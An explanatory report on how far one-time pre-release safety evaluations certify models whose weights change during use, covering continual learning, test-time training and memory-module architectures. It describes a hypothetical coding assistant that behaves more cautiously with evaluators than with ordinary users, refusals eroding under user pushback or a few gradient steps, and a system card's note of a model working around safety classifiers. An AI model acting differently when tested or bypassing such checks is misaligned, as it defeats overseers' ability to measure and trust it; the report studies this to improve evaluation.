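# What a one-time evaluation can certify about AI models whose weights keep changing

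## How models are tested before release, and why fixed weights matter

A pre-deployment evaluation is a set of tests that a developer, or an outside body such as a government AI safety institute, runs on an AI model before its release. Some tests measure capability, such as whether the model can find flaws in software. Others measure behaviour, such as whether it refuses to help someone make a weapon. The developer often publishes the results, and customers, regulators and the company's own staff rely on them for as long as the model is in service. They can do so because the model people use is usually an exact copy of the one that was tested. Several newer techniques remove that guarantee by letting a model keep learning, and therefore changing, after its release.

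### Weights, gradient steps and fine-tuning

The models discussed here are neural networks, programs that pass information through layers of connected nodes. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength, and a large model has billions of weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, training algorithms adjust these weights when the model makes mistakes. The finished weights determine how the model responds to an input, apart from some deliberate randomness in the choice of words.

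Training moves the weights by small amounts. The training program runs the model on some data, measures the error, works out for every weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would reduce that error, and shifts all of them a little in the better direction. This is a gradient step. With θ (theta) for the full list of weights, d for the data, L for the error and η for the size of the step, it reads

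θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old; d)

where ∇L, the gradient, records how steeply the error rises as each weight rises. The formula contains no term for anything outside d. If d consists of questions about Python, the step reduces the error on questions about Python, and its effect on the model's medical advice or on its refusals is a by-product that nobody has computed.

Developers begin with pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and gives the model its general knowledge. Post-training then turns the raw model into a usable assistant. Much of it is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of data, such as a collection of radiological images. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a variant of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.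 To a grid of weights W, LoRA adds the product of two thin grids, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds almost 16.8 million numbers, while two thin grids of width 8 hold 65,536 in total, about 0.4% as many. Deleting BA restores the original model exactly, but while BA is in place the model's behaviour depends on the sum, so a tester has to treat it as a different model.

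In this report, θ₀ denotes the weights that the testers examined, and θₜ denotes the weights after t updates. An update may be a single gradient step or many thousands. A model is frozen if θₜ = θ₀ for as long as people use it.

### Train, freeze, evaluate, deploy

In a 2026 post for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, Fazl Barez describes the life of a present-day language model in four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Parth Asawa of UC Berkeley gave the same description in a 2026 talk for AI Engineer. A training run of perhaps a few weeks produces a frozen checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, which the company deploys. In practice the steps overlap, because developers alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specification. They run most of the tests in the published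 report at the end, on the weights intended for release.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with identical weights and different safeguards, is such a report. It covers seven areas, including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, alignment and general capability. Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training synthesise a known weapon, but that it could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In an automated audit, the model showed slightly more misaligned behaviour overall than Claude Opus 5. When the model was used inside the company, monitoring caught it working around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. According to the introduction, the evaluation results come from the final snapshots of the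 model unless the card specifies otherwise, so they are findings about θ₀.

Such findings are imperfect even for a model that never changes. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), testers usually evaluate models with a mixture of synthetic, hand-written and real prompts chosen for being difficult, severe or adversarial, so the results may correlate poorly with behaviour in ordinary use. Models also sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between performance in controlled tests and performance on real tasks. If the weights are frozen, these errors at least stay stable. People are using the same model that was tested, so later evidence about it can correct the testers' mistakes.

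Much besides the safety report depends on the weights staying fixed. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists what a model accumulates between release and retirement: a benchmark report, a review by red-teamers (testers who attack the model to find its faults), integration tests, and increasingly an external sign-off. All of these refer to one exact set of weights. Liu and colleagues consider the loss of that certification the main drawback of letting a deployed model learn, ahead of the cost of computing time.

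### New versions and learning during use

Developers update frozen models at intervals by gathering feedback, fine-tuning a new version, testing it and releasing it in place of the old one. Each version finishes training before its release and does not learn while people are using it. The new version has its own weights, θ₀, and can have its own report.

In continual learning, a model learns from new experience over time without retraining from scratch. Its weights change while it is in use, and users may encounter the new weights before any tester does. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, defines the term in nearly the same way. It excludes new releases and one-off fine-tuning ordered by a customer, because each requires a deliberate act, and reserves the term for systems that adapt automatically. The distinction between new releases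 and continual learning becomes less clear when a company shortens the interval between versions from months to hours. For users, the important difference is whether anyone tests the updated model before the next conversation.

Their definition also includes systems that accumulate information within one conversation, and systems that write notes to an external store and read them back later, as the memory features of chatbots do. The weights don't change in either case. Barez insists on separating these cases from changes to the weights because an operator can delete a harmful document from a store, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. This contrast is a little too stark, since an operator who has kept a copy of θ₀ can always go back to it, though doing so discards everything the model has learned since, good and bad.

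Fixed weights do not guarantee fixed behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that current models already lose capability, and sometimes their guardrails, over long conversations. Freezing the weights removes one source of change, and a tester can reproduce the others by giving the same checkpoint the same text.

### Chan's keynote and the CodeBot example

In the keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), Stephanie Chan argues that many methods for evaluating and aligning AI assume a single static model, and discusses two of them. Chan gave the keynote at CoLLAS 2025, a conference on lifelong learning, and repeated it at Harvard and Stanford in February 2026. Chan also returned to the argument in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML.

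A model card is a document that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a kind of nutrition label for models. Anthropic's system card is similar. A model card reports the results of extensive tests run on the model at release. Chan argues that if the model then changes, nobody can assume the results still hold, and the tests cost too much to repeat after every change. Chan also describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of post-training in which developers reward the answers people prefer, as too large and expensive to repeat each time.

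The point about cost applies more strongly to a full round of RLHF than to smaller amounts of training. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post in a series on agents that learn, describes a hypothetical deployed model that receives a small amount of character training each day before returning to service. This is affordable in principle, but whether it would keep the model's behaviour from changing is an open question.

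If developers repeatedly run the same evaluations on a model that is still learning, the model may adapt to them, especially if test feedback feeds into its learning. Chan names two existing tools that might still work for such models. Classifiers that screen inputs and outputs work during use, so they do not depend on a test before release. Metamorphic testing checks that certain relations between answers hold even when the correct answers change. For example, traffic laws may differ between 2025 and 2030, but a self-driving car should obey them equally by day and by night. Chan adds that nobody has yet applied either tool to continual learning and that the two are probably not enough.

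In the keynote, Chan treats the loss of alignment as closely related to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose earlier learning when they train on something new. A method that lets a model learn without forgetting might therefore preserve its safety training too. In the updated slides, Chan notes that forgetting has become less of an issue, thanks to larger models, LoRA and mixing old training data with new. But a model that retains its safety training can still acquire a dangerous skill that it lacked when it was tested.

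Barez's post uses the example of CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant. Before release, evaluators find that it refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities, and writes secure code by default, and it passes. If CodeBot's weights are frozen, these findings stay valid until the next version. Barez also considers a case where the weights update whenever users accept, reject or correct CodeBot's suggestions, and follows it through six months of use.

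In one scenario, security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting them. Earlier measurements of its capability are then out of date, though nobody intended the change. In another, users push back when CodeBot refuses a request. Most of them have honest reasons, so CodeBot, which learns from user satisfaction, learns that pushback usually comes from legitimate users and refuses less over thousands of conversations. In the last scenario, CodeBot learns to recognise the formal, systematic questions that evaluators ask and becomes more cautious with evaluators than with everyone else.

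These mechanisms could operate, but Barez does not measure how fast or how often they do. Frozen models already detect some tests, so learning in use would worsen an existing problem. Ordinary use cannot change a frozen model's weights, though, so only a model that keeps learning could gain capabilities or lose refusals that way. Barez writes figuratively that the evaluation of such a model has a half-life, but a regulator would need a measured rate of drift to set an expiry date. Barez outlines some remedies, such as limits on drift, and acknowledges that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models in January 2026. Several companies are now building products that learn from use.

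*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* attributes the change to the loss of a "last-mover advantage". When developers train, freeze, evaluate and then deploy a model, the safety work comes last, after all the training that could disturb it. Once a model learns during use, the latest influence on its weights is its users' most recent input.

### What a user needs to know

Let P be a property that matters to a user, such as "fulfils no more than 1% of requests for malware". An evaluation before release gives evidence that P holds for θ₀, the weights that were tested. Someone who uses the model after t updates needs P to hold for the updated weights, θₜ. These depend on the update procedure, the fixed rule by which the system changes its weights, and on data that did not exist at the time of testing. The reachable models are all the versions the procedure could produce from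 θ₀, given the data it might receive. A test before release protects every user only if P holds for every reachable model.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, give this demand a mathematical form. Let φ be a score for bad behaviour, averaged over the tasks for which the developer originally trained the model, and let δ be the highest average that anyone will tolerate. An update mechanism M, which takes the weights and a dataset D′ and returns a change to the weights, is δ-safe if

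for every D′: E[φ(θ₀ + M(θ₀, D′), x, y)] ≤ δ

where E is the average over inputs x and correct answers y from the original tasks. If φ records whether the model fulfils a request for malware, x ranges over such requests and δ is 1%, then a model that fulfils 0.2% of them on the day of the test is within the limit. The definition further requires that no dataset at all, however strange or hostile, could push the share above 1% after an update.

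Because D′ may be empty, θ₀ itself has to pass, so the ordinary test is still necessary. If the update mechanism M never changes the weights, as in a frozen model, passing that test is also sufficient. For any system that learns, a good result for θ₀ cannot show whether the system meets the definition until someone specifies M. Two companies could start from the same tested weights, attach different update procedures, and end with one system that is safe under the definition and one that is not.

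For most systems in use, nobody can meet the standard of "every dataset". A weaker standard is that P hold for the models likely to arise. Pacchiardi and colleagues ask how likely a system is to develop undesirable behaviour over typical sequences of inputs. This evidence is easier to gather, but it protects against accidents more than attacks, because an attacker chooses the inputs and has no reason to choose typical ones.

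An evaluation of θ₀ does not certify the updated model, even if θ₀ can be recovered. Companies often store weights in rounded form to save memory, and Liu and colleagues limit their updates so that rounding the updated weights reproduces the released file. They state that the release's validation does not carry over, because the updated model computes a different function. In a run of six successive learning tasks, the score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, had dropped 8.2 points after the first task, although the released file could still be recovered bit for bit.

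### Four questions for sorting the cases

How much we can infer about θₜ from a test of θ₀ varies between systems, depending mostly on four facts about the update procedure.

Whether a company can check an update before people use it depends on what triggers the update. If the company starts a training run on its own schedule, it can inspect the data first and test the result before release. If the model updates each time a user accepts a suggestion, the company has no chance to do either, and people outside it decide what the model learns from. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* stresses this loss of control over data. Developers can curate their training material to avoid teaching bad habits, but by default nobody selects the data from daily use with safety in mind.

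If learning changes only a LoRA addition or a separate module, the rest of the network stays as it was when tested, and an operator can compare the model's behavior with the addition on and off. This makes the change easier to find and undo, but its effects can still be large because every answer comes from the whole network. Barez warns that nothing separates the weights that produce refusals from the weights that produce skills, and this warning applies in full when learning changes all the weights.

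How long a change lasts also matters. A system that discards its update after each answer starts every time from θ₀, so it can reach only the models that a single input can produce. If updates persist, each one starts from the weights left by the last, which testers may never have seen, and the distance from θ₀ can grow with t unless something in the procedure bounds it.

Finally, systems differ in how many users share the changed model. If everyone shares one model, there is only one θₜ to test at any moment, but one user's data can change the answers everyone else gets. If each customer has a private model, a bad update affects only that customer, but there are many more models to test. Chan asks the audience to imagine that every Fortune 500 company has its own model, updated every minute. That would produce 720,000 new sets of weights a day, and Anthropic's card for a single set is more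 than 200 pages long.

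## Test-time training that is undone after each answer

In test-time training, a system changes a model's weights to answer one request, then discards the change. Because nothing accumulates from one user to the next, this is the easiest form of learning during use to test. Even so, a test of the frozen model can give the wrong result.

### The procedure

When a request arrives, the system saves a copy of the tested weights, θ₀, and gathers training data. This may be the request itself, solved examples that came with it, or related documents it looks up. The system takes a few gradient steps on that data, answers with the changed weights, and then restores θ₀. With LoRA, it only has to delete the added weights.

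Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, write the change as

θ′ = T(θ, D; λ)

Here θ stands for the weights before the request, which are always θ₀ if the system resets properly. D is the adaptation data, and λ stands for the operator's settings, such as the size and number of the gradient steps. The training procedure T turns θ, D and λ into θ′, the temporary weights that produce the answer. With a single gradient step, T is the same update as in ordinary training.

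This kind of test-time training is still mostly a research technique. Antonelli and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that no company offered a dedicated service for it, so researchers run it on their own machines or through commercial fine-tuning services.

### Images, documents and puzzles

Statisticians were fitting a separate model around each query in the 1970s. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) brought the idea to deep neural networks that recognise objects in images. Such networks make many more mistakes when pictures are noisy or blurred. A new picture has no label to train on, so Sun and colleagues rotated it by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained the network to predict the angle, which the computer already knew. The two tasks share the network's lower layers, so learning to predict the angle also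 adjusts the features used to recognise the object. After ten gradient steps on versions of the one picture, the network classified it and the system discarded the update. On CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 small photographs, the error rate was 15.9%, compared with 16.7% for the same network kept frozen.

Practice on one task can help or harm another, and a short calculation gives the condition. Let L_s be the error on the rotation task and L_m the error on recognition. A small gradient step of size η on the rotation task changes the recognition error by about

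−η (∇L_m · ∇L_s)

The recognition error therefore falls if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. Sun and colleagues proved a version of this for smooth, convex error functions. In their real networks, the improvement had a correlation of 0.93 with the product of the gradients across 75 sets of distorted images. The approximation also holds if L_m is any other error. If L_m measures how often a chatbot fails to refuse a dangerous request, a step on unrelated text will strengthen or weaken its refusals depending on the sign of the product.

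Sun and colleagues also tried an online version, which updates the weights once per image and never resets them. It did better than the resetting version on most distorted images, and its accuracy was still rising after tens of thousands of images. This gives operators a reason to drop the reset when their inputs resemble one another.

Hardt and Sun's *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models* (2023) applied test-time training to text, using an index of 210 million passages from the Pile, a public collection of training text. For each new passage, the system retrieved the 50 most similar passages, took a gradient step on each in turn, nearest first, and then reset the model. Bits per byte, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell by 20% overall and by more than 60% on computer code. Hardt and Sun considered letting the changes accumulate, but thought this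 would make sense only if successive passages were alike. The method is slow. Each lookup took more than a second on 180 servers, before any training. The *Reproducibility Report* (2025) on this work used 20 neighbours instead of 50 because running time was limited.

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) applied test-time training to ARC, a collection of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle comes with two to seven solved examples, from which the solver must work out a rule. The system hid one solved example at a time and trained the model to reconstruct it from the others. It flipped, rotated and recoloured the grids to produce up to 250 training items per puzzle, and trained a separate LoRA addition for each puzzle. Accuracy on the public validation puzzles rose from 18.3% to 47.1%, and reached 53.0% when they applied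 the procedure to another team's model. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 varied reasoning tasks, average accuracy rose from 50.5% to 57.8%. Some tasks got worse, including evaluating logical expressions, where accuracy fell from 85.7% to 80.4%.

The competition report *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) described test-time training as a dominant approach among entries built on language models. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) is a controlled study of how the amount of training before and during the test affects two newer systems.

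### Reinforcement learning during the test

The language models above learned to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training changes the weights to make the high-scoring attempts more likely. At test time the correct answer isn't available, so the score has to be based on something else.

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) bases the training reward on a majority vote. The model answers a question 64 times, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 if it doesn't. Training on these rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with seven billion weights, from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the same model's score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

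The majority vote can be wrong. If 40 of the 64 answers are "7" and the correct answer is "9", training rewards the 40 wrong answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the popular wrong answer then gains a larger share of the vote in each round, and proposes checking answers with an outside tool. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) reports that there is still no formal account of when such votes are reliable, which makes these methods harder to design.

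Zuo and colleagues trained the model on a whole benchmark at a time (80 rounds for AIME) and then measured its score, without resetting it after each question. D was the full set of questions, so the answer to any one of them depended on the others.

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, trained on one problem at a time. They chose problems for which a program can score any proposed solution, such as making a piece of code run faster. Their method, TTT-Discover, had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, write 512 attempts, scored them, updated a LoRA addition, and repeated this for 50 rounds. A run cost about $500. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, but here a single excellent solution was worth more than many decent ones. The training objective therefore gave an attempt with reward R a weight proportional to

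e^(βR)

where β sets how strongly the best attempts dominate. With β = 3, an attempt that scores 2 counts about 20 times as much as one that scores 1. A further term penalised departures from the original model. At the end, the method returned only the best solution, so it did not matter whether the trained model was good for anything else.

In January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported new records on most of the problems they tried. They lowered the best known upper bound in a 1955 number theory question, Erdős' minimum overlap problem, from 0.380924 to 0.380876. Their code for a calculation used in predicting protein shapes ran in 1,161 microseconds on an H100 chip, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry in a past competition.

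The frozen model was also given the same budget of 25,600 attempts. On the Erdős problem it reached 0.380906, which already beat the earlier record. On the protein calculation its best code took 5,390 microseconds, almost four times as long as the human entry. An evaluator who tested only the frozen model would have estimated the system's ability fairly accurately in number theory but badly underestimated it in programming. No fixed correction to the frozen model's score would have made both estimates accurate.

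Later work on this kind of search uses many of the same problems. *CURIO* (2026) adds a reward for curiosity and uses models with up to 235 billion weights. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) examines an alternative that keeps the weights frozen and updates a memory instead. A tester would then have no changed weights to account for, but would still have to run the model with its memory on.

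### Refusals after training on a plain request

Antonelli and colleagues measured how test-time training affects safety when nobody tampers with the training. They had each model answer 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, ten times each. They then trained the model on the plain wording of the request, with nothing added, and had it answer again to see whether it would still refuse. Another model, Llama 3 70B, judged the answers.

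The average share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer rose from 4% to 17% under LoRA. The table gives this share, in percent, for each model and number of gradient steps. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of weights.

| Model | No training | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 10 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 0 | 22 | 22 | 2 |
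| Llama 3 70B | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8 | 26 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2 | 38 | 16 | 4 | 14 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 4.0 | 12.9 | 9.7 | 7.4 | 5.7 |

The 17% figure uses the number of steps that gave the worst result for each model. An operator would choose one setting and keep it, and for any fixed number of steps the average never exceeds 13%. The 17% figure also counts a case as harmful even if only one answer in ten is bad. The harmful share of individual answers rose from about 1% to 8%, again using each model's worst number of steps.

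With 50 requests, each one counts for two percentage points. The rise for Qwen2.5 7B, from one request to 19, is far too large to be due to chance, but the rise for Llama 3 70B, from two to four, could easily be due to chance.

The two largest models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, hardly changed, and Antonelli and colleagues describe larger models as resilient. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they did not tune the training settings separately for these two models, and they note that doing so might strengthen the effect. On a different set of 48 requests, about weapons, explosives and illegal drugs, the share for Qwen3 32B rose from 10% to 25%, while Llama 3 70B stayed at 2%.

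The settings for the smaller models are biased toward weakening refusals, because Antonelli and colleagues chose them for that purpose in their experiments on malicious use and then reused them here. An operator who chose settings to improve the answers might see a smaller effect. The effect also depended on the kind of update. Gemma 7B's share never rose above its starting value of 10% under LoRA, but it reached 18% when training could change all the model's weights.

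Antonelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-120b on Tinker, a commercial fine-tuning service from Thinking Machines. Neither model gave any harmful answers after five or ten steps on the plain request. For Qwen3 8B, this fits the results on their own machines, where only 2% of answers were harmful after five or ten steps and the one large rise came after a single step. Tinker also lets users control fewer of the training settings. The null result is reassuring about Tinker with those settings, but it is weak evidence about other services with different settings.

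Antonelli and colleagues suspected from the start that safety training is superficial enough for a few gradient steps to weaken it. Training on a request might make a model more likely to grant it simply by making the model more obliging in general. Llama 3 8B fits that explanation. It wrongly refused harmless requests 30% of the time before training, and only 10% after two steps. In Qwen2.5 7B, however, one step produced the largest rise in harmful answers but also raised refusals of harmless requests from 2.4% to 6.8%. That looks more like general damage to the model's ability to tell which requests to refuse.

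Antonelli and colleagues report that when people try to defeat the safeguards, every model tested gives harmful answers to most requests. They propose a detector that providers could run.

### Broken outputs and the automatic judge

Test-time training also caused the judge to make errors. A model that trains on one short text can overfit, learning that text so closely that it loses the ability to write anything else. Some of the adapted models wrote an agreeable opening line and then stopped. Others repeated a phrase for the rest of the answer, wrote gibberish, or returned a template with its blanks unfilled. None of these answers would help anyone do harm, but the judge often mistook an agreeable opening for compliance.

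To measure the error, Antonelli and colleagues started with 300 answers that people had already labelled safe or unsafe. The judge got 27 wrong, for an accuracy of 91%. They then added 50 broken outputs from their own experiments, and the judge called them all unsafe. That made 77 errors in 350, and accuracy fell 13 points to 78%.

To fix this, they added a second automatic check that tests only whether a response is a real answer. An answer counts as harmful only if it passes that check and the safety judge also labels it unsafe. The first version of the check rejected some genuine answers because the benchmark had cut them off after 150 tokens (words or parts of words). After they revised it to ignore such cuts, it detected all 50 broken outputs without adding any errors, and accuracy on the enlarged set was 92.3%. The figures in the table above already include a check of this kind.

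The judge's 91% correctly measured how well it graded ordinary outputs, but adaptation produced kinds of output that the original benchmark did not contain. An evaluator who switches adaptation on therefore has to recheck the grader as well as the model. Otherwise, part of the measured loss of safety may be a loss of coherence.

### Testing the model together with its update procedure

If the system restores its weights every time, its answer to a request x comes from the weights

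θ′(x) = T(θ₀, D(x); λ)

where D(x) is the data that the system gathers for that request. The operator can fix θ₀, T, λ and the rule for gathering data on the day of release. The only thing left to vary is x, so the model and its update procedure together form a fixed function of the input, apart from the usual randomness in sampling. Sun and colleagues make the same observation about images: if an old picture comes up again, it simply goes through the training again.

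A one-time test can cover a system that resets its weights after each answer, in the same sense and with the same gaps as it covers a frozen model, but the test has to run with adaptation switched on. With adaptation off, Qwen2.5 7B gave a harmful answer to one of 50 requests. With one step of training, it gave harmful answers to 19. If the system adapts before every answer, a test of the starting weights θ₀ does not describe any answer a user will receive. A result with adaptation on also holds only for the settings tested. Llama 3 8B passed all 50 requests after one step of training but failed 11 after two.

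How much the test has to cover depends on where D comes from. If the system trains only on the request, a good range of requests also gives a good range of training data. If users supply examples, as in the ARC puzzles, the tester has to vary the examples as well as the question. In Hardt and Sun's method, D also depends on the database. Adding documents to it changes what the model will do without changing any of the tested weights, so testers should report the database version along with the model version.

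Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, show how much the choice of training data can matter, even when all of it is harmless. They applied the majority-vote method to five small models, using competition mathematics as the training data, and measured how often the models gave harmful answers before and after. On one large set of harmful requests, no model's rate changed by more than three percentage points, and most results on two other sets were similar. When they added 50 ordinary instruction-following prompts from a public dataset to the mathematics, the rate of harmful answers rose in all three models for which they report this experiment. They attribute the rise to the rewards making the models better at following instructions in general, including harmful ones. An evaluator who adapted the models only on mathematics would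 have found almost no increase in harmful answers.

Cost also limits this kind of test, because each question needs its own training run. A few gradient steps on each prompt are affordable. At TTT-Discover's price, however, a 200-problem capability test would cost about $100,000, so evaluators would have to choose a small number of problems and accept more uncertainty.

This reasoning depends on resetting the weights after each answer. It also applies to networks that make such updates inside their own layers, if they are also reset each time. The online version that Sun and colleagues tried keeps its updates, so an answer depends on all the earlier inputs and their order. Even with only 1,000 possible requests, there are 10³⁰ possible sequences of ten.

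## Networks with memory modules that learn as they read

The systems in the previous section put a finished model through further training. In the networks described here, training happens inside the model's own layers whenever it reads something. Developers want such networks because they handle long texts efficiently. Testers need to find out whether results from short prompts still describe the model after it has read several hundred pages.

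### Fast and slow weights

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which handle earlier text through a mechanism called attention. For each token it reads, a transformer computes a key, which works like a label, and a value, which holds content, and stores both in a cache. To produce the next token, it compares a query with all the stored keys and mixes the values whose keys match best. The cache keeps everything, so the work per token grows with the length of the text. Recurrent networks, an older design, keep the work per token constant by compressing the text into a state of fixed size, which has to leave some information out.

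A memory module is a recurrent state made of network weights, called fast weights. A training rule changes them as the model reads, so that they store what it has read. The rest of the network consists of slow weights, which training sets before release and which stay fixed during use. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) describes the fast weights as a memory specific to one sequence of text, and the slow weights as having learned how to construct each update and use the result. Below, W stands for the fast weights and W₀ for their values at the start of a text. The tested weights θ₀ consist of the slow weights and W₀.

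### A memory trained on one token at a time

The simplest possible memory module is a single number, W. Each token supplies a key k and a value v, and the module should return v when it receives k. Its error, the inner loss, is

ℓ = (Wk − v)²

and after each token the module takes one gradient step:

W ← W − η∇ℓ = W − 2η(Wk − v)k

where η is the learning rate, the size of the step.

Suppose W starts at 0, η is 0.25, and the first token has k = 1 and v = 2. The module returns 0, the gradient is −4, and W rises to 1. If the same token comes again, the gradient is −2 and W rises to 1.5, three quarters of the value. If the next token has the same key but v = −2, the gradient is 7 and W falls to −0.25, which more than reverses the first two updates.

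A module that started at 0 and read a single token with k = 1 and v = −0.5 would also end at −0.25, so someone who inspects the memory afterwards cannot tell the two histories apart.

In a real module, k and v are lists of numbers and W is a grid. Writing one pair changes the answer to any other key k′ by

−2η(Wk − v)(k · k′)

If the two keys are perpendicular, their product k · k′ is zero and the older memory does not change. But a grid with 100 columns can hold at most 100 mutually perpendicular keys. A text of 100,000 tokens produces many keys that overlap, so each new entry alters some of the old ones.

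### TTT layers

*Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced test-time training (TTT) layers, which build this rule into language models. Three grids of slow weights turn each token into a key, a value and a query. The layer trains W on the key and value, then outputs W's response to the query.

Training such a network involves two nested loops. The inner loop resets W to W₀ at the start of each text and changes it as the network reads. The outer loop is ordinary pre-training over many texts, which adjusts the slow weights and W₀ so that the network predicts text well when the inner loop runs. The network thereby learns which features of a token are worth storing.

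The memory is a single grid in one version, TTT-Linear, and a small two-layer network in the other, TTT-MLP. Updating the memory after every token is slow because each gradient depends on the one before, so Sun, Li and colleagues computed the gradients for 16 tokens at a time. They trained models with 125 million to 1.3 billion weights and compared them with a transformer and with Mamba, a popular recurrent network. On texts of 2,000 tokens, TTT-Linear, Mamba and the transformer performed about equally well. At 8,000 tokens, both TTT versions predicted text better than Mamba. On longer texts, their predictions kept improving as they read, whereas Mamba's stopped improving after about 16,000 tokens. TTT-MLP had more potential on long texts than TTT-Linear but ran slowly on real hardware.

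Sun, Li and colleagues also proved that the layer's output is identical to that of linear attention, a well-known recurrent layer, if the memory is a single grid that starts at zero and the layer computes every gradient from that starting point. They proved that the output is identical to that of ordinary attention if the memory instead keeps a list of all the tokens and compares the query with each. So "weights that train while reading" and "a state that stores the text" can describe the same calculation.

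### Titans

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, kept the key-value loss and changed how the memory uses it. They treat the gradient as a measure of surprise, by analogy with the human tendency to remember unexpected events. In the example above, the surprise was 4 at the first reading, 2 at the second and 7 when the conflicting value arrived. After a surprising moment the gradient can shrink quickly, even though the tokens that follow may be important. Titans therefore carries some of the earlier surprise forward, and it lets old content fade:

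S_t = μ_t S_{t−1} − η_t ∇ℓ(W_{t−1})

W_t = (1 − α_t) W_{t−1} + S_t

S is the accumulated surprise, μ sets how much of it carries over, and α sets how much the memory forgets, with a value of 1 erasing it completely. The network computes new values of μ, η and α from each token. With μ at 0.5 and no forgetting, the second reading in the example would take W to 2 instead of 1.5. If α stayed at 0.01, an entry would keep 37% of its strength after 100 tokens and less than 0.01% after 1,000.

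A Titans model combines this memory with attention over a limited stretch of recent text and with a set of learned vectors that stay fixed during use. The models had 170 million to 760 million weights. In one test, the model had to find an item hidden in 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text. The best Titans variant found 95% to 98% of the items, depending on the type. TTT layers found 88% of the easiest type, 4% of another and none of the third. When Behrouz and colleagues removed forgetting from the memory module, accuracy on long texts fell from 92.7% to 85.6%.

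*Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that the original Titans results were difficult to reproduce because the paper came without code and did not fully specify several design choices.

### End-to-end test-time training

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) drops keys and values from the inner loss. Its model is a transformer whose attention covers only about the last 8,000 tokens, and it trains on what it reads by predicting the next token, as in pre-training. After every 1,000 tokens, a gradient step on its prediction errors updates the feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network.

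Feed-forward layers process each token separately and hold much of what the network learned in pre-training, so changing them risks erasing knowledge. To protect it, Tandon and colleagues gave each affected block a second feed-forward layer that stays fixed during use. The outer loop also prepares the model for its updates by running them on each training text, measuring the remaining error, and adjusting the starting weights to reduce it. Without this preparation, the updates hardly helped in a small demonstration. The preparation makes training on 8,000-token texts 3.4 times slower than for an ordinary transformer.

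The largest model had three billion weights. At 128,000 tokens it predicted text slightly better than a transformer with full attention and read its input 2.7 times faster. It was far worse at exact recall. The table shows how often, in percent, each three-billion-weight model found a number hidden in a text.

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
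| Full attention | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 86 |
| Attention to the last 8,000 tokens, no learning | 100 | 43 | 28 | 16 | 5 |
| Same attention, with end-to-end learning | 99 | 43 | 28 | 16 | 5 |

Beyond 8,000 tokens, learning made no difference to this task. The scores are close to the chance that the number is within the last 8,000 tokens, which is 50% for a text of 16,000 tokens and about 6% for one of 128,000. The fast weights evidently captured the text's style and subject, which help with prediction, but lost the arbitrary number.

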